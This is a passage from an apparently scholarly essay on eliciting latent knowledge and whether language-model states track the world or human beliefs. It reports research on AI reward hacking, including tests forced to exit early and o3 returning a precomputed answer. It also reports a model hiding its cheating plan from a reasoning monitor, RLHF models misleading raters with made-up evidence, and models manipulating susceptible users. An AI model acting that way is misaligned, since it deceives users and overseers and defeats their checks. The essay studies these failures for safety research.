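Christiano and colleagues first consider penalising complexity. A human simulator must fully describe how people reason about the vault, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's variables and people's. Suppose it takes 10 million numbers to describe the human reasoning and 2 million to describe the dictionary. The penalty then favours the direct translator. But the dictionary becomes more complicated as the predictor does, while the description of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor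 represents the vault as atoms, the translator has to get from atoms to molecules, then solid objects, then diamonds. If the dictionary took 50 million numbers, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the direct translator, which can look up much of what it needs because the predictor has already computed it. A human simulator has to reason through the whole human network to answer even one question. The counterexample is again a very large predictor, in which looking up a result means combining a huge number of variables. If the human reasoning is fairly easy in the training cases, simulating it will take less computation. Christiano and colleagues think this idea is more promising, because training cases that require hard enough reasoning might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

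The next penalty applies when the reporter uses variables that the predictor computes late. The predicted video is computed last, so a reporter that depends on it is suspicious. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears an hour later. A direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen tears, because that determines what a person would believe.

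The order can also be reversed when a very competent thief deceives the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. The predictor may then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will stay or people will believe it has stayed. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty will favour a reporter that fails to report the theft.

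Two more penalties have similar weaknesses. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with many different predictors, and developers could penalise it for that. But a bad reporter could avoid this penalty by detecting when it is attached to a different predictor and giving nonsense answers. Developers could also compare answers across cases and penalise suspicious patterns, such as mentioning tampering only when people could see it. But a bad reporter might learn to give answers that pass any consistency check people can apply.

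These counterexamples describe only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that simple training on easy cases would produce a direct translator. They look for a method that works for any predictor because they fear that a method that works for today's systems could fail suddenly with more capable ones.

### Searching for truth without labels

If people's answers cause the problem, one response is to avoid using them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to find truth in a model's states without labels marking which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

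They gave a model each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then subtracted the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. The probe assigned the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimised

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

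The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and if both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of probes trained without the right answers, using six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the questions, the probes' average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias. Probes trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. On GPT-J, the only one of the six that predicts text purely from what comes before, the probes trained without the right answers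 averaged 61.7%, the model's own corrected answers 56.0%, and the probes trained with the right answers 78.1%.

The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probes' accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case the model's states held better information about the right answer than its output did, as one would expect if it was imitating someone who answers questions wrongly.

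Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe would have zero loss if it set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and did the reverse for the rest. Any other way of dividing the questions into two groups would also give zero loss.

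The proof shows that such probes exist but not that the method will find them, so the researchers tested whether it does on DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word, some of them perfectly.

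In another version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted her opinion rather than whether the review was positive. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear pattern only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, which is a fact about the text rather than about her belief. They also ran an experiment in which Alice hadn't yet stated an answer. The prompt described her as always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and almost half of the probes then predicted her wrong answers. Matching words can't explain this result, but the prompt describes what Alice says, not what she believes. Two simpler unsupervised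 methods still mostly identified the right topic.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that stricter consistency tests won't solve the problem, because a simulated person's beliefs can be consistent too. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from states that represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and all of these states might pass the tests. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the failures to the method's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the subtraction.

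None of this shows that the models lack a state that tracks truth. Probes trained with the right answers worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Training on prediction could also produce such a state, because it can make text easier to predict. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* trained small models on texts that each contained two claims, which tended to be either both true or both false. A model that can tell whether the first claim is true can predict the second more easily. It is difficult to find that state without relying on people's answers in cases where people could be wrong.

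### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on easy, trustworthy cases still work when a model's output is wrong. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, the mistake in addition problems was to treat a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high, so with Bob in the prompt, 23 + 45 = 78 counts as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false.

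The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. To allow for differences between sets of questions, they calculated

share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the right answers with Alice. These averaged 0.53 and 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap means a score of about 0.79.

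| Type of probe | Training examples | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, both answers shown | Alice, easy | 75% |
| Supervised, question only | Alice, easy | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All, without labels | 15% |

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap on questions no harder than those it was trained on. Probes worked better in the middle layers than in the last ones, which fits the idea that late states are more closely tied to the output. Contrast-consistent search did badly on the mixture of Alice and Bob, the setting its designers intended it for. The researchers also built a detector that learned what is normal for Alice's easy cases and then separated Bob's hard cases from hers with a score of 0.95. People can use such a detector to judge when to distrust an answer, but not to find the right one.

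The probes therefore detected more than what the model was about to say, but they may not have detected the truth. Because Alice is always right, a state for "what Alice would say" would give the same results as a state for the right answer, even when Bob is answering. Researchers could distinguish the two by making Alice systematically wrong about one subject, training the probe on other subjects, and checking whether its output on the first subject matches her wrong answers or the right ones.

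The models were also trained on both right and wrong answers, and the prompt marked which to give. A human simulator would be harder to detect, because nothing in the prompt would mark the cases where people are wrong.

### Tampered measurements and models that explain states

Roger and colleagues (2023) designed tests that more closely resemble the vault. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger's team trained models on several measurements that stand in for an outcome, then trained probes or fine-tuned the models to predict the outcome itself, using only examples in which the measurements were accurate. In the vault, this would mean training on cases where three sensors correctly show the diamond in place, and testing on cases where the diamond is gone but someone has made all three sensors show it in place.

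Mallen and colleagues trained the right answers into their models, and Roger and colleagues didn't. Mallen and colleagues think this makes their own design more like the supervision of a capable model, but the same difference makes Roger and colleagues' design better for studying what prediction alone produces. If a model learns only from measurements and a probe can still recover the outcome when the measurements are false, the state the probe reads can't simply be a record of the measurements.

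A reporter can also be a language model that explains another model's states in sentences. Karvonen and colleagues trained such models in *Activation oracles* (2025), which Friedl and colleagues list among methods for predicting what a model believes. Such a reporter can describe much more than whether a statement is true, but it has the same problem as the vault's reporter if people can judge its answers only in cases they understand.

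If a state contains enough information to identify the text the other model is reading, the explainer could also go wrong by working out the text and answering from its own knowledge of what people say. To test for this, researchers could change what the state encodes about the diamond while leaving its information about the text alone. The explainer's answer should change if it translates the state directly and stay the same if it works from the text.

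*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and asking it in use to answer for an ideal evaluator. A direct translator and a simulator of ever better human evaluators could both fit that training. Their answers would differ if even the best human evaluators shared a mistake. The simulator would repeat the mistake, much as a model that imitates a more thorough onlooker misses tampering that no human understands.

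### "Someone wrote X" and "X"

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system called Scientist AI, whose training data would distinguish claims from facts. A newspaper's sentence would become something like "The newspaper wrote on 3 May that the river had flooded". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would appear as plain statements, such as "The gauge read 4.2 metres". An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), connects it with eliciting latent knowledge, because people want to know whether X is true, not whether someone would say X.

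Whenever the data record that someone claimed X, a component called the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The predictor learns to give each such statement its probability given the evidence, according to Bayes' rule. People can then query the probability of "The river flooded" directly. In the example of Australia's capital, the probability that someone writes "Sydney" could be 0.6 even though the probability that Sydney is the capital should be close to zero.

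One fact can explain what several sources wrote. In the earlier example, one newspaper report raised the probability of a flood from 1% to about 31%. A second, equally reliable and independent report would raise it to about 95%, but if the second newspaper only copied the first, the probability should stay at about 31%. A system that tracks sources this way would benefit from separate variables for the flood and for each report.

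The proposal is still at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues state what converting the data has to achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. They also describe two of their main claims as assumptions that need testing. One is that facts will usually explain the data better than other variables, because a single fact accounts for many claims. The other is that the distinction between claims and facts will carry over to subjects where the system has seen few plain statements.

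Labelling a variable "X is true" doesn't make it represent whether X is true. If all the sources relied on the same faulty bulletin, "the bulletin reported X" would explain their claims just as well. Bengio and colleagues accept that the label alone can't determine the variable's meaning and that the wider pattern of evidence has to help determine it. Measurements help because they don't depend on anyone's belief about the flood. In subjects with few measurements, such as ancient history, a variable for what experts accept could fit the data as well as one for what happened. The system would then have to generalize from gauges and proofs to claims that nobody can check, just as the vault's reporter has to generalize from visible thefts to hidden ones.

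Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The design requires the Explainer to put its reasons into words, and training penalises reasons that don't fit the probabilities the predictor assigns. But the predictor could still contain information that no sentence in the system expresses. If its states divide the world in ways people have no words for, asking it questions won't bring that information out.

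## Whether fine-tuning changes what the states are about

Like the reporter in the vault example, most chatbots learn from people's answers. After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on example answers, human preferences and tasks that a program can check. Success then depends on more than matching text someone has written, so fine-tuning could give the model's states functions that pre-training did not.

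### What each kind of training rewards

Instruction tuning usually keeps the loss from pre-training and applies it to the example responses. The only check on a response is the judgement of the person who wrote it. If she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and writes that, the model gets a lower loss by predicting her answer than by predicting the correct one. Instruction tuning therefore changes who writes the training text, from a huge number of people on the internet to a small group of careful writers. The arguments that the model's states are about text, or about the people who write it, apply much as before.

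This kind of training can also reward a model for stating things it has no information about. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that a model was slow to learn example answers containing facts new to it, and that it became more likely to make things up as it learned them.

Preference tuning uses comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then train the language model to score highly with the reward model while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. Its loss for a single comparison is

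loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − ln(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))])

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the response the rater preferred, and y₋ is the one she rejected. The probability the model gives a response is π now and was π₀ before this stage. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The rater affects this loss only by deciding which response is y₊ and which is y₋. Nothing in the formula stands for whether either response is true. Take the earlier model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%. Suppose 90% of raters prefer "Canberra" and β is 0.5. The average loss is lowest when the σ term for "Canberra" equals 0.9, which multiplies the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" by

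(0.9 / 0.1)^(1/β) = 9² = 81

The odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" rise from 2:3 to 54:1, which gives "Canberra" a probability of about 0.98. If 90% of raters had preferred "Sydney", the same calculation would have given "Sydney" a probability above 0.99. Preference tuning can therefore correct or entrench a mistake that pre-training rewarded, depending on whether the raters know the right answer.

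In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task many times and a program decides which attempts pass. Training then makes attempts like the passing ones more probable. For a mathematics problem, the program may compare the final answer with a stored one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on test inputs. An attempt can pass without convincing a person that it is correct. However, people usually wrote the stored answers and the tests, and if a stored answer is wrong, training rewards a wrong solution.

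| Training | What it rewards | Who or what checks | Target it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | The wording of the example | The person who wrote it | The text, or the writer of the examples |
| Human preferences | The response that raters prefer | Raters, or a model that predicts them | What raters believe, and the world as far as they are right |
| Checked tasks | An attempt that passes | A program | Whatever the program tests |

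### Tuning for factual accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on preference tuning. Developers often ask raters to judge responses partly on accuracy, so success depends on facts about the world as well as on which words are likely. Suppose a model has one state that tracks whether a river flooded in a given year and another that tracks which answer sounds familiar. When the two favour different answers, relying on the first wins more comparisons, so training increases its influence. The first state then persists because it carries information about floods, which satisfies their requirement of a history of selection. In a blog post, they call this their most straightforward argument. The argument covers only subjects in which developers emphasised accuracy, so it might not apply to a state about rivers if the tuning was on medical answers.

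The weak point in the case for the world view is its reliance on human raters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of a model's output. The preference formula supports this, because it rewards a false answer that raters believe as much as a true one and gives no reward for a true answer they disbelieve. Unlike the monkeys' false alarms about eagles, false answers that win approval help a model during tuning, so a defender of the world view can't dismiss them as Papineau dismissed the alarms.

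The defender can appeal to what the developers wanted. If a maker calibrates a thermometer against a faulty standard, its function is still to measure temperature, but it does so wrongly. Similarly, developers hire raters to find out whether answers are true, and would regard an approved falsehood as a failure of the rating. Shea allows functions that come from design. But on this defence, the comparisons alone no longer determine whether the target is the flood or the rater's belief in it. That also depends on the developers' purpose. The developers don't have to interpret each state, but content still depends on people in a way that Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument was meant to avoid.

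### A standard that belongs to someone else

To support his charge that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters, Cojocariu compares the model with a frog. Three things coincide in the frog's case. The world does the selecting, the frog's own contact with flies sets the standard, and the benefit is the frog's survival. A language model learns from text, the raters' experience sets the standard, and the benefit is adequate language. A rater may well consider whether a response is true, but the model receives only a number that changes the probability of similar responses. Arai and Tsugawa likewise say that models are open to truths about the world only through the people who supply training text and feedback, and that these people can distort those truths.

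Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of "heavy" and "outside" soon changes, because gravity is weaker and going outside is deadly. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text from Mars. This shows that its states change with the text about the world it is trained on, not with its surroundings. It doesn't show that the states are only about text, since a person who slept through the journey might make the same suggestion on waking.

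The objection that a fine-tuned model borrows its standard of success from its trainers is more serious, but a borrowed standard doesn't always prevent states from being about the world. Suppose a trainer hides explosives in a suitcase and rewards a dog for sitting beside it. The dog has no use for explosives, and the trainer decides what counts as success, but the states that guide the dog to the suitcase are still plausibly about explosives, or at least their smell.

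Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse stopped tapping when a questioner who knew the answer made a slight, unconscious movement. Rewards from people had taught Hans to respond to the questioner instead of the sum, much as the human simulator answers from what a person would believe.

The dog could learn about explosives because it could smell them itself, without relying on the trainer. A language model trained on text gets both its information and its rewards through people, so Cojocariu's objection is stronger against the model than against the dog. The objection is weaker when raters consult measurements. If a rater checks an answer about a flood against an automatic gauge, the gauge links the reward to the river without relying on the reporter, though the reward still depends on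 the rater's verdict.

### A marginal procedure and a lucky model

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about anything. GPT-3 impressed people who used it as a chatbot before any fine-tuning, and on its release it beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. People ask whether models have meaningful states because the models perform impressively, so he thinks it would be odd if the answer depended on a procedure that explains so little of that performance. He turns instead to theories of linguistic meaning, on which a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to an existing language, even if its internal states lack mental content.

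Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the content of a system's states is separate from how well the system performs. Simple animals have states that are about things, and a complicated system might produce impressive output without having any such states. So a procedure that adds little to a model's abilities can still introduce a new standard of correctness.

That answers the complaint about size. A harder problem for their argument is that a state can survive fine-tuning without being selected by it. A state that already tracked floods after pre-training may survive because none of the comparisons concerned floods, or because the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour preserved it, rather than because it tracks floods. Researchers could test for selection by fine-tuning two copies of a model with the same penalty, one on comparisons that favour true answers about floods and the other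 on comparisons made without regard to truth. If the state gained influence over the answers only in the first copy, that would be evidence that its accuracy preserved it.

The role of training history is clearest in Coelho Mollo and Millière's "Lucky Pre-Training" example, in which a model reaches a fine-tuned model's weights through pre-training alone. The lucky model's states lack whatever content the fine-tuned model's states get from preference tuning. If *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is right, the same vector is about human beliefs in the fine-tuned model and about word statistics in the lucky one. On a structural theory like Kiefer and Hohwy's, the two models' states must have the same content.

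Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even an untrained model whose random weights happened to work well could gain content from a short period of fine-tuning. Suppose this took 100 tiny updates. Users would notice no change, and interventions would have practically the same effects as before, yet some states that had been about nothing would now be about rivers. This is in tension with their view that a theory of content should help to predict the effects of interventions. They can answer that content also has to explain why a state is there and what counts as an error. Similarly, a heart formed by chance would pump blood without having the function of pumping it.

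### What fine-tuning does to the states

Nobody will find a pair of models like those in Lucky Pre-Training, but researchers can compare a real model before and after fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for several families of models. Fine-tuning didn't change where the models stored facts. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed very similar, and the original model's version still worked for interventions on the fine-tuned model. The direction linked to refusing a request changed much more, and the original model's version worked poorly on the fine-tuned model.

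So the truth direction mostly predates fine-tuning. This supports Grindrod's suspicion that what matters happens before fine-tuning, but it doesn't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, who can say that an old state acquired a new function, as feathers that kept animals warm later helped them fly. There is also no sign that fine-tuning redirected the states from word statistics to human beliefs, though such a change might not be detectable because the difference would be in the states' history.

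Fine-tuning can evidently change what a model represents as true without giving it a new way of representing truth. In the experiment with texts about rival worlds, fine-tuning changed which claims a model's states marked as true, but the original direction could still be used to identify true statements about cities.

Fine-tuning might leave so much unchanged because, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah hold, it mainly selects and refines a persona that the model already had. In the mixture formula for writers, this changes the probability of each kind of writer and little else. Suppose a pre-trained model assigns a 20% probability to a question being answered by a careful expert, who is right 95% of the time, and 80% to it being answered by someone who is right 40% of the time. The model should answer correctly 51% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the expert to 90%, the model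 should answer correctly 89.5% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about any subject.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a case of this kind of spread in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. About 20% of the time, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same in both versions, so the difference came from what the examples implied about the character supplying it.

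If fine-tuning mainly selects a character, the flood state would keep whatever content pre-training gave it, and fine-tuning would determine whether the assistant's answers rely on that state. This fits the writer view of the assistant's answers better than the writer view of every state, because imitating a careful expert is useful only if the model can supply what the expert knows.

### Raters who approve of wrong answers

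If preference tuning selects states for tracking facts, approval and accuracy should rise together. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct, then compared the judgements with the known answers. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 points on the programs.

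Some of the fine-tuned model's answers about the passages contained made-up evidence or cited only the evidence that supported them. Some of its programs were harder to read, or passed the simple tests a hurried rater would try but failed others. Nobody had asked the model to mislead people, but responses with these features had won comparisons, so training made them more common.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers rewarded models for approval from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave acceptably with the others. To treat users differently, a model has to carry information about them, and the training rewarded it for using that information. This is better evidence that the models have states about people than that they have states about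 people's beliefs.

These results show that training on approval can select for persuading raters where they can't check the facts, but not that the model's states stop tracking the facts. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues compared what models asserted with the probability the models gave a claim when asked about it separately. After RLHF, the assertions followed those probabilities much less closely. Liang, Hu and colleagues interpret this as indifference to reporting the truth rather than confusion about what is true. They inferred the model's opinion from its answers, not its internal states, so the interpretation needs support from probes.

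Wen and colleagues tried a probe that works well on models deliberately trained to deceive, but it failed to pick out the misleading answers in their own models. Perhaps these models had no state marking those answers as wrong, in which case they were mistaken themselves. Or perhaps they had such a state, but the probe had learned to detect something peculiar to deliberate deception.

### Programs that pass the test

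Replacing raters with a program removes the incentive to persuade, but a model can pass the program's checks without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reasoning model that was trained to write programs that passed a set of tests. The model learned to make a program exit before all the tests had run, which the checker counted as a pass, and its written reasoning sometimes described this plan. When the researchers trained the model heavily against such reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan.

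METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found similar behaviour outside training in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks and in less than 1% of its attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. When the task was to make a program faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. o3 answered no when asked afterwards whether conduct like this matched what the user wanted.

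Neither the text view nor the writer view describes these cases well. To exploit a checker, a model needs accurate information about the checker, which is a real program on a real computer and has no beliefs. The reward selects states that track something in the world, but it is the wrong part of the world for anyone who wanted working software. A test result lies between the reward and the program's behaviour, just as a reporter's belief lies between a sentence and a flood:

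how the program behaves → test result → reward

If the tests cover only three lists, a program that stores those three lists already sorted gets the same reward as one that can sort. A state that represents whether a program will pass is then always useful for getting reward, while a state that represents whether it works is useful only when the tests separate working programs from broken ones. More varied tests make passing and working coincide more often, as independent eyewitnesses did for the weather and the bulletin. O3's answers about its own conduct suggest that it had information about both passing and working, so ignorance of the task can't explain its cheating.

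### Training a model to act

A pre-trained model can't observe the river, but some developers now train models whose actions have effects outside the text. When a model runs code during training, the next tokens it receives come from the computer. If the code reads a river gauge, those tokens depend on the water level and not on anyone's belief about it. Training with such tools gives the model the kind of separate route to the flood that Dretske's rule needed to determine whether a state is about the flood or about the writer's belief in it.

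Connecting a model to images or a robot isn't enough to change what its states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, has states about the things in the images, because its training rewarded only correct matches. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot to carry out. They argue that the model's states gained no new content from the robot's body, because the robot's successes and failures didn't change the model's weights.

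RT-2, by contrast, was further trained to map camera images and instructions to movements. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add newer examples, including Google's Gemini Robotics, which learned from images, language, the robot's position and records of movement. They think at least some states in such systems persist because they help choose actions that bring about a result in the world.

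Whether fine-tuning changes what the states are about depends on how the training scores an action. RT-2 represents robot movements as tokens and learned to produce them by predicting recorded demonstrations. If the task is to pick up a cup, a movement that matches the record lowers the loss whether or not it would have picked up the cup, so it can still be argued that the states are about the record. Success is tied more closely to the cup when the robot tries to pick it up during training and a sensor registers whether it rose. Even then, the sensor could fail, as the camera in the vault could.

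Cojocariu would not accept either kind of training as sufficient. He holds that grounding comes from a series of encounters, each from one place in the world and each mattering to the organism, and that attaching a camera to a system trained on huge batches of data doesn't supply this. A commenter on the blog post raised the opposite worry, that the teleosemantic standard is too easy to meet, because people also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. A teleosemanticist can accept that a controller has a very simple state about temperature or speed, since the theory began with examples such as toads and bacteria, but must explain why this doesn't make content trivial.

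In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned to predict how its actions will affect its surroundings. Their proof recovers these predictions from the agent's choices. Suppose opening a floodgate lowers the river 70% of the time. The agent can choose between two goals. The first is to open the gate 100 times and see the river fall at most r times, and the second is to open it 100 times and see the river fall more than r times. A good agent pursues the second goal when r is 50 and the first when r is 90. It should switch when r is near 70, and the switching point reveals its estimate of the probability. The estimate has to be more accurate if the agent fails less often or can manage longer goals.

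The theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, that the number of states is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal in a large family. The result doesn't hold for an agent that optimizes only for the next step, and a language model in pre-training isn't pursuing such goals. Real agents fall well short of the assumptions, although the proof allows for some failures.

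The theorem assumes complete observation, which removes the distality problem. If an agent observes the river itself, there is no intermediate signal that its states could be about instead. A model that acts through text observes messages, gauge readings and program output. If those observations met the theorem's conditions, the theorem would establish that the model can predict how they respond to its actions. A competent agent that controls a floodgate through a faulty gauge would have to predict the gauge. It would have to predict the river as well only if some of its goals or later observations depended on the water in a way the gauge missed.

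The theorem also concerns what the agent's choices imply, so it leaves open whether the agent has a separate state for the river or uses one when it chooses. Researchers would have to look for that state with probes and interventions. They could train an agent to keep a river below a certain level by moving a gate, with a gauge that sometimes sticks and a reward that depends on the real water level. If editing one of the agent's states changed how it moved the gate without changing its prediction of the stuck gauge, the agent would be using information about the river that it hadn't just copied from the gauge. Training would also have selected that state because it helped control the water, and the reward would not have depended on any rater's belief.
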